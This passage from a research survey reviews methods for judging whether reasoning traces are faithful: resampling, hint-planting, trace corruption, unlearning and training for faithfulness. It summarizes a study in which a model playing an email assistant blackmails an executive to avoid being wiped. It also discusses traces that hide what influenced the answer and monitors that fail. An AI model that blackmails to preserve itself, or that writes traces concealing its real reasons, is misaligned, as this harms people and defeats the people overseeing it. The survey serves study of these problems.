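Bogdan and colleagues also used attention weights to look for important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the weights between every two sentences, then measured the attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrate it on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and identify them by the kurtosis of the attention scores, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, so the role is fairly stable across problems.

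Receiver heads attended most to sentences involving planning, uncertainty management and self-checking. To test whether these heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they disabled other heads from the same layers. When they disabled 256 heads, the difference between the two conditions was only 4 points, well within the margin of error.

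Attention weights alone don't establish that one sentence affects another, as the dispute over them showed. Attention suppression tests for an effect by blocking all later tokens from attending to one sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. It aims to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. However, sentences are never blocked this way in normal use, so some of the change may be a reaction to the blocking itself.

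Both measures agree only weakly with resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for receiver-head scores and 0.20 for attention suppression, though the suppression figure rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider the suppression figures substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and the rollouts are noisy. But at a correlation of 0.2, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Self-checks, for example, receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but score low on counterfactual importance.

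*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied receiver heads to a 7-billion-parameter model and again found that many high-scoring sentences were planning or self-reflective. This supports the finding about attention but does not replicate the resampling results, and the two measures correlate too weakly for one to be used in place of the other.

### Sentences that come back

When the model replaces a sentence, the same idea may return three sentences later. The rollouts then show almost no effect, because the idea was never really gone. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly:

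1. Regenerate the trace from the chosen sentence.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, regenerate again from there.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, and count the rounds.

The count is the sentence's resilience. The rollouts without the idea then give a stricter measure of importance:

importance++(S) = D[ p(outcome | nothing like S from this point on) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

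They applied both measures to a blackmail scenario adapted from research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex reads that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose him. The traces often contain sentences that seem to state a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival".

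For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds, and their importance, measured as a divergence, was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 4 percentage points. Inserting extra statements about survival also made almost no difference. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The original measure, which doesn't check whether an idea comes back, had given all types of sentence about the same importance.

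Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are after-the-fact rationalizations, but they don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a motive. The experiment removes a sentence from the trace but leaves the prompt intact, including the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to pursue its goals. A model could act on the emails and the instruction without writing that it wants to survive. Changing the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex would test the motive more directly.

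The stricter measure is also open to selection bias, because it keeps only the rollouts in which an idea never returns, and those may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a rollout in which the model decides early to write a polite farewell email is less likely both to mention survival and to end in blackmail. This bias would normally make self-preservation look more important, so it probably doesn't explain its low score, but it could inflate the scores for planning.

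### Handwritten and resampled edits

Many earlier experiments changed a trace by inserting a new sentence. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write that sentence at that point, and on-policy if it plausibly would. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many next sentences from the model and pick one with the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

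Researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning to discourage blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other traces had little effect on how often the model engaged in the behavior. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior.

The table shows what happened in the text right after the insertion, for blackmail and for math problems. (In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.)

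| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Math: no effect | Math: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as resampled ones. In math, it ignored resampled sentences more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

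The content of the sentences may explain part of the difference. A typical handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to anything. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came directly after a far-fetched idea about Kyle's passcode, so it was clear which idea it doubted. A handwritten sentence that named the weak point in the plan might have worked as well. Either way, an experimenter who inserts a generic sentence and sees no change can't conclude that the model's reasoning has no effect on what it does.

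### Nudged reasoning

A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers commonly demonstrate this by adding a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", to a question and checking whether the trace mentions it. Macar and colleagues used such hints to find where in the trace an unmentioned hint has its effect.

They had DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B answer each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first sentence of that trace after the question, without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first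 three, and so on.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted portion of the trace grew. It should have jumped at a single step if the hint worked through one bad step, and the transplanted text should have had little effect if the model had ignored its trace and taken the professor's answer. Macar and colleagues call this gradual influence nudged reasoning: the hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls, how it frames them and whether it goes back to check. Hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

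This is more worrying for anyone who monitors traces for lies, since there may be no single false sentence to find. But the gradual rise may not be due to the hint. All 40 traces ended in the hinted answer, and any reasoning that leads to (B) would presumably make (B) more likely as one copies more of it. Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer would help test whether the hint caused the rise.

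Du and colleagues left the hint in place and got a different result. They gave the smallest Qwen3 model 100 stories about moral conflicts, with or without a hint about who was in the right. Without the hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, because the hinted answer was often nearly certain from the start. The two results are compatible, because a hint in the prompt can determine the answer regardless of the trace, but once an experimenter removes the hint, it can influence the answer only through the trace.

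Macar and colleagues also studied bias in hiring. They gave Qwen3-8B eight résumés for a mid-level IT job, each under four names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They generated 500 traces per version, resampled once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings, rather than running many rollouts on a few traces. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of positive decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Sentences that appeared more often for the Black female candidate than for the white male one tended to raise the share of positive decisions (r = 0.25).

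The sentences in the trace account for an estimated 77.5% of the gap between these two candidates. This estimate comes from a regression on which sentences appear, not from resampling, and it was significant for five of the eight résumés. A sentence can predict the decision without causing it. In the paper's data, 99% of traces with "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a rejection, but the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision.

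### The text and the computation behind it

Resampling measures how a piece of text affects the outcome, but it doesn't show how the model uses the text or what the model would have computed internally without it.

Du and colleagues describe a strong model evaluating a logical expression. If the model gets the right answer from any starting point, every step has an advantage of zero, even one that computes a necessary part of the expression. They also found that thinking mode increased the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step onward, from 24% to 61%. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from problems that are "effectively solved before the response begins". This conclusion is too strong, because a high success rate at the first step may mean either that the model already has the answer or only that it can reliably find it by writing a trace.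 Forcing an immediate answer would help distinguish these cases. If forced answers are wrong and full rollouts are right, the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach the answer.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, raises a different objection, which applies to experiments that limit the length of the continuations. When the success rate jumps at some point in a trace, the text may contain a breakthrough, or the remaining work may just have become short enough to fit the limit. To distinguish these explanations, Bulut also runs fresh attempts with the same total number of tokens. Across 89 math problems and two small models, only one of the 178 combinations met the criteria for a trace with value that a fresh start could not match.

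The existing text still helped. In nine cases where Bulut could match the token budgets exactly for a long trace, continuing it beat starting over every time. But with more tokens, fresh attempts reached the 75% success threshold in 11 of 13 cases, which suggests the text mostly saved work. Individual results are unreliable because each point has only four continuations, and a true success rate of 50% would produce three or more successes out of four 31% of the time.

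The length problem is less serious for *Thought Anchors*, where rollouts continue to a final answer, but Bulut's comparison with a fresh start is still relevant. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved in 25% to 75% of new attempts, so although the proposal to convert to decimal rescued that particular trace, the model could often solve such problems without first going wrong.

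### Cost and cheaper estimates

Explaining one answer in *Thought Anchors* takes roughly 30 million tokens. A trace has 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, and each sentence gets 100 rollouts that on average have about half of those tokens left to write. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens, which cost $2 at the time, for each of their much shorter answers. Macar and colleagues consider their methods better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. Pooling similar sentences across traces, as in the résumé study, reduces the number of rollouts per trace, but the result then describes a type of sentence rather than explaining a particular answer.

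*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that generates no new text. It leaves out one sentence of the prompt or finished trace at a time and measures how the log-probability of every later sentence changes. A linear model turns these changes into a score for each pair of sentences. With 150 sentences in total, this takes about 150 passes through the model, or some 630,000 tokens for a trace of the same length.

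Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with a masking method from *Thought Anchors* that uses about as much compute. They tested both on four reasoning models and five datasets, using deletion curves. AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by margins ranging from less than 1% to about 21%. Asking a language model to rank the sentences gave much worse results, even when that model had written the trace. As with MExGen and ContextCite, the test resembles the method, which favors AttriCoT somewhat.

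They did not compare AttriCoT with full resampling, which measures something different. In the terms of Nguyen's contract, AttriCoT holds the later sentences fixed and measures how much an earlier one supports them. For the base-16 problem, it could show that the proposal to convert to decimal made the following calculation more likely, but not that many rollouts would have ended at 20 bits without the proposal.

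## Tests of whether written explanations are faithful

Resampling can measure a reasoning trace's effect on the answer because the answer comes after the trace. An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't affect that answer. Researchers test these explanations by changing the input, so that they know at least one thing that affected the answer, and then checking whether the explanation reflects it. They test traces in similar ways, and also by damaging the trace or altering the model.

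### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into an input until the model's answer changed, then looked for those words in the new explanation. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model labels the pair neutral and explains that not all men are tall. When "blue" is inserted before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model switches to contradiction and explains, "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the label.

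The experiments used small T5 models and three datasets: e-SNLI (caption inference), CoS-E (commonsense questions) and ComVE (spotting which of two sentences violates common sense). For each example, a trained editor model tried four short insertions at each of four positions, and a simpler procedure tried random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two methods found failed explanations for up to 37% of examples in e-SNLI, 59% in CoS-E and 52% in ComVE. For the model that reached 59%, an insertion changed the answer in 67% of examples, and the explanation did not mention the inserted word in 88% of those.

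None of these figures estimates how often explanations are unfaithful. Trying more insertions would find more failures, and an example passes by default if no insertion changes the answer. The inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, which the explanation might correctly cite. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this is rare, but they didn't check.

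Their second test turns the explanation into a new input. One model labeled a pair of texts neutral, explaining, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." It answered entailment when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original label. The original hypothesis also said that the people were about to go into a work building, which may have been the real reason. The test found failures in up to 40% of ComVE examples and under 10% of e-SNLI examples. It relies on explanations that follow fixed templates, and it could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs.

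### Mentioning everything

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out two flaws in the insertion test. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The test also checks only whether the top label changes, so it counts an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

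Their correlational counterfactual test measures the effect of each insertion by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the labels y

It then calculates the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Suppose four inserted words produce distances of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the first two words, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.19. If they mention all four, the mentions don't show which words had larger effects.

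The two tests can rank datasets in opposite orders. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterward (ECQA is another set of commonsense questions):

| | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation missed a word that changed the answer | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
| Correlation between effect and mention | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Explanations for ECQA score best on the original test and worst on the new one. They are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention nearly every inserted word, whether or not it mattered. Writing the explanation before the answer lowered the correlation on e-SNLI and ECQA but raised it on ComVE, so an explanation that can influence the answer isn't reliably more informative.

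Both tests only look for a matching string of letters. A synonym counts as a miss, and an illogical explanation passes if it contains the right word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) introduces a simpler version, phi-CCT, that records only whether the answer changed. It predicts most of the variation in the original scores, and it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. (A related measure, Entropy-CCT, applies the idea to explanations of uncertainty.)

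### Changing a concept

Random adjectives rarely involve anything people worry about, such as a patient's sex or the size of a trial. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) therefore tests whole concepts. A helper model rewrites each question with one concept changed, and a statistical model estimates how much each change affects the answers. The paper then compares these estimates with the influence that the tested model's explanations imply each concept had.

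For the green tea claim, suppose the explanation is that the larger trial deserves more weight. If changing "300 adults" to "30 adults" doesn't change the verdict's probabilities, the explanation cites something that had no effect. Suppose also that changing "green tea" to "coffee" in all three texts changes the probabilities a lot. The passages still conflict in the same way, so the verdict must depend on something the model learned about the drinks, which the explanation leaves out.

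Matton and colleagues found explanations that left out the influence of social bias, and explanations of medical answers that misstated which evidence had mattered. The method can detect the influence only of concepts that the helper model changes. Like leave-one-out scores, it can also miss the influence of redundant concepts, so an explanation that correctly cites two of them may look unfaithful.

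### Planting a hint

The most common test for traces is to plant a hint, such as the professor's opinion that Macar and colleagues used. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked whether 3! equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model multiplies 1, 2 and 3 and answers 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3" and answers 3, without mentioning the suggestion.

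Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One hint was to reorder the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always (A). Such hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and the traces almost never mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Both models are now much less capable than the best available.

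In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young extends the test to open-weight models, because earlier work of this kind had covered few systems. In a companion paper, Young argues that the acknowledgment rate depends on who or what decides that a trace has acknowledged a hint, and so is not an objective property of a model. To support this, Young applied three classifiers to 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models, ranging from 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For example, a trace might mention the professor's suggestion only to say that it agrees with the model's own calculation, and one classifier could count this as an acknowledgment while another does not.

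The test also assumes that the model can recognize the hint's influence. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model can't report what it hasn't recognized, such as the fact that the right answer to every example was (A). This is a fair point about the model's honesty, but the trace would still mislead readers about why the model chose (A).

Some traces look unfaithful even without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time, so at least one argument had to be wrong. The pairs show that something other than the stated facts influenced the answers, but they don't identify it.

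### Damaging the trace

Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), changed the trace instead of the question. They used four tests:

- early answering, which cuts the trace short and asks for an answer;
- adding a mistake to one step and having the model write the rest again;
- paraphrasing the start of the trace and having the model write the rest again;
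- replacing the trace with filler, such as a row of dots.

The answer should stay the same after paraphrasing and change in the other three cases. If a trace contains 1 × 2 × 3 = 8 and the model still answers 6, the model did not use the trace to reach its answer.

The model may also have noticed the mistake. A model that can multiply three small numbers without written steps should reject the 8, so failing the test on an easy question may be a sign of competence. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the traces in the original experiments improved accuracy only slightly, so it is hard to tell whether a model was relying on the trace or on the question. Arcuschin and colleagues found a more concerning version of the same behavior, in which models made errors in their traces and later corrected them without saying so.

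The results also depend on where in the trace the corrupted step falls. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which corrupting a step stopped having any effect 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. By then the model has presumably settled on an answer, so a test that corrupts only late steps would make most traces look as if they had no influence on the answer.

### Unlearning a step

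Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, leave the text alone and alter the model's weights. Their method, FUR, works as follows:

1. Find questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace.
2. Split the trace into steps.
3. Retrain the model so that it becomes less likely to produce the information in one step, with a penalty for changing its other predictions.
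4. Ask the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful.
5. Go back to the original weights and repeat for the next step.

A trace passes if at least one of its steps passes. Suppose a model recommends a spa trip for someone's health and writes that rest is good for people. If it switches to recommending restaurant food after unlearning that rest is healthy, the trace included something the model was relying on.

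This is the only test described so far that changes the model itself, so it avoids unnatural edits to the text. However, its first condition excludes questions that the model can answer only by writing out its reasoning, which are the questions where the trace matters most. Retraining can also damage more than the intended fact. If each round had a 7% chance of changing the answer by accident, a ten-step trace would pass more than half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The method suits factual questions better than mathematics or code, because making a model less likely to write "5" or "+" affects every calculation that uses them.

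### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), warn against treating traces as explanations, citing hint experiments among other evidence. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), reply that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over billions of numbers, so any short text about it must omit some of it.

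Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models multiple-choice questions with one of three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, the answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the answer. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the reasoning traces didn't mention it. They then ran other tests on these traces. In many settings, replacing the trace with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60%. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that FUR could evaluate passed its test.

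Their second argument is that the hint often appears if one samples more traces. If n traces end in the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two hints it barely rose.

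Faithful@16 can be high even when few traces mention the hint. If only 4 of 40 traces do, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat curves for the other hints count against luck, because luck should produce similar growth for every hint. But luck would produce much the same pattern if the mention rate differed between hints, since a rate of 10% gives a steep curve and a rate of 0.1% gives a flat one. Also, someone who relies on a trace normally sees only one, rather than 16.

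The third argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

If p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, 0.35 with only the hint and 0.40 with only the hinted trace, the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.30. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares.

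These results show that the traces affect the answer, and they fit with the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues describe. They don't rule out rationalization, because a trace can influence the answer and still misrepresent why the model wrote it. If a model decides on (B) because of the professor and then makes up an argument for (B), copying that argument into a prompt without the hint will still make (B) more likely. Replacing the argument with dots could change the answer for the same reason.

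The language model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was also often wrong about which ones did. It agreed with Zaman and Srivastava's own annotations 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the traces mentioned the hint, so always answering "no" would have given 84% agreement. The judge would have reported a similar overall rate, 14%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

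In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examines what a reader can work out from a trace, whether or not the trace mentions that the model used a clue. METR treats the trace as a scratchpad, not as a story about the model's thinking. An automatic detector that read the traces identified 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the others. When a clue was too complicated to use without written steps, the trace almost always showed that the model had used it.

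*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports worse results on nine tasks, where both human reviewers and monitors built from frontier models often did no better than chance. The tasks came from a search for cases in which reading the trace fails, so the result doesn't conflict with METR's. Together, the two results suggest that a trace is a good guide when the model has to write its reasoning down and a poor one otherwise.

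Zaman and Srivastava are probably right that the hint test measures reporting more than faithfulness in general, but for many purposes reporting is what matters. A bank that wants to know whether an applicant's name affected a loan decision needs the trace to mention any such effect, and an incomplete trace may leave it out.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank make a broader objection to every test that compares only a model's inputs and outputs. Faithfulness is about the process inside the model, which these tests don't measure. A model could use separate sets of weights to answer and to explain, yet give explanations that match its answers on every test, or it could use the same weights for both and contradict itself. They conclude that the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

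To support this, they ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and 5 tasks and found that the tests gave different verdicts. They also introduced their own measure, CC-SHAP, which does not require editing the input. It computes Shapley values for each input token twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and compares the two sets. One way to compare them is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly. If three parts of the input contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the cosine similarity is 0.46.

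Parcalabescu and Frank consider CC-SHAP a small step toward measuring faithfulness, but still a measure of self-consistency. It doesn't show whether an explanation is true. An explanation that got the role of the word "not" backward could still score 1 if it depended on the same tokens as the answer. CC-SHAP also has the limits of Shapley values, which it estimates from few samples.

Their objection is correct about the model's internal process, and since the tests disagree, at most some of them can be measuring it. But many people who ask for an explanation want to know what would have changed the answer. That is a question about behavior, and a test that changes the input addresses it directly. The claim that self-consistency is necessary is also debatable. An explanation that correctly names two of three influences would fail an insertion test aimed at the third, even though everything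 in it is true.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges explanations entirely by whether they help an observer predict a model's behavior. The observer sees how a model answered one question and tries to predict its answers to related questions, with and without the model's explanation. The paper's measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is based on how much the explanation improves these predictions. The study covered 18 proprietary and open-weight models, including Gemini 3, so it is much closer to current systems than most of the work on hints. Explanations improved the predictions, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same behavior by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

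Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. An average gain can hide these cases, which may matter most. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about useful but unfaithful highlights also applies here, because an explanation might help an observer predict answers without describing how the model reaches them. The warning applies less strongly when the observer has to predict answers to new questions, since random markings that accompany correct answers would not help with that.

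### Training on one test and checking the others

If the tests all measured the same quality, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tried this with a framework called FaithMATE:

1. Sample several traces for each question.
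2. Score them with one faithfulness test.
3. Train the model on the highest-scoring traces, or train it to prefer the highest-scoring trace for each question over the lowest-scoring one.
4. Score the new model's traces with all the tests.

They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). They used Lanham's four tests, CC-SHAP and FUR. They scored Lanham's tests by how much the answer's probability dropped after damaging the written reasoning. They left out hint tests because the results depend too much on how one decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

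Training on one of Lanham's tests improved the FUR score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on FUR improved the scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun, Wang and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry and recommend FUR as the more reliable training target. However, the two rates are almost the same, and the second leaves out one combination of model and training method on LogiQA. The sizes of the gains support their claim better. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler test achieved 83% of the improvement in FUR that training directly on FUR did, but on LogiQA, training on the early answering test achieved only 23%.

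Gains from training transferred less well between Lanham's tests. Training on one test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Three of the tests reward a model for changing its answer when the trace changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping its answer. The paraphrasing score likely fell because the model had learned to react to every edit, including harmless ones.

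The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA. The last row is for a model made by adding together the weight changes from two separately trained versions.

| Training | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
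| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Early answering + filler | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The combined model's scores are two to three times as high on the first three tests, so its answers depend much more on the trace. The scores don't measure whether the trace gives the model's real reasons. A model that only got worse at answering without a trace would also score higher on early answering and filler.

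In one example, Qwen2.5-7B chose the spa trip before training but wrote that the main benefit of a spa is often cosmetic and might not improve health. After training, it cited the fact that rest is good for health. Sun, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the shared gains to this kind of agreement between the reasoning and the answer. We would expect this from Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, since a model can learn to write arguments that fit its answers without changing how it chooses them. Accuracy also rose by 6% to 8% on OpenBookQA, where the traces only had to connect a given fact to an option, but hardly changed on LogiQA.

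### Tests with a known right answer

Agreement among tests can't show that any of them is valid, because they could all be wrong in the same way. Sun, Wang and colleagues don't claim to have validated the tests. Validating them would require explanations that researchers already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

One way to get explanations whose faithfulness is known is to edit a fact inside a model, as Zaman and Srivastava did in an earlier benchmark. Suppose a model is edited to treat Lyon as the capital of France, then asked whether the French capital is on the Rhône. If it now answers yes, an explanation that names Lyon reflects the edited fact, while one that names Paris doesn't, so a good test should score the first higher. However, an inserted fact may not work inside the model in the same way as one it learned in training.

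Another test is to have people label individual traces. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) compared 11 methods for detecting unfaithful traces and found detection harder on questions that require specialized knowledge and with more advanced models. Human labels have the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised, because an annotator can see that a trace contradicts itself or skips a step but not what the model computed. So the labels are more reliable evidence that a trace is unfaithful than that it is faithful.

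### Making explanations more faithful

Several methods try to base the explanation on a measurement of what affected the answer. G-TEx, from a chapter of Sun's thesis, first extracts a highlight explanation, then encodes the highlighted text as a graph that guides the written explanation. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) also guides the explanation, using attribution scores, and reports significant improvements across several models and datasets.

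Written explanations guided by attribution scores can only be as faithful as those scores. If a method gives each of two duplicate passages a score of 0.4, the explanation may wrongly present both as necessary, and a fluent sentence gives readers less reason to doubt this than a row of scores would. The guidance also encourages the model to repeat words from the input, which raises its score on the original insertion test whether or not those words affected the prediction, so Siegel and colleagues' correlational test is a better check.

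The same applies to *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), in which a model criticizes its explanation and rewrites it. The evaluation uses the insertion test and looks for the exact inserted word, so a rewrite that is longer and quotes more of the question would score better.

The other main approach is to train the model itself. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to give explanations that match their decisions, and the gains carried over to new subject areas. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not produce comparable gains. FaithMATE had a similar result. Training on good traces alone raised faithfulness scores by an average of 0.013, while training on pairs of good and bad traces raised them by 0.020, though both gains are small on scales that run to 1.

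Other kinds of training may reduce faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Such a reward does not depend on whether the model's trace is connected to its answer. Developers widely use this kind of training for reasoning models, so it might erase small gains from faithfulness training.

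### Unfaithful traces and uncertain answers

Faithfulness may also be related to the model's uncertainty. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps that an answer should depend on, given their meaning, with the steps that affect the answer's probability. Answers that depended more on steps that should have been irrelevant tended to have higher predictive entropy, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88. For steps further from the answer, the relationship was much weaker and sometimes reversed.

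Question difficulty could explain much of this correlation, since a hard one may make a model both less certain and more easily influenced by irrelevant text. If the pattern holds, traces are least trustworthy when the model is most uncertain, which is also when readers are most likely to consult them.

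## Sampling many answers to measure uncertainty

A trace that ends in a confident answer is one of many the model could have written, and others may end in different answers. Running the model repeatedly on the same input shows how much its answers vary. Researchers often use this variation to estimate a model's uncertainty about a free-text answer, because the probability of any single text is a poor measure of it.

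### The probability of one text

A text's probability falls as it gets longer, and a reasoning trace can add hundreds of tokens to a short answer, so the probability of the trace and answer together can be too low to reflect the model's confidence in the answer. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of those tokens serve grammar and flow and have little to do with the answer. The probability of the answer alone, given the finished trace, is too high, because the trace has usually settled the answer by then.

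A better measure is the answer's average probability over all traces, but the number of possible traces grows exponentially with length. Li and colleagues approximate that average without generating new text. Their method, UQAC, starts at the answer and follows attention weights back through the trace to find at most ten key tokens. It then swaps in likely alternatives one token at a time, which produces about seven versions on average, and adds up their probabilities.

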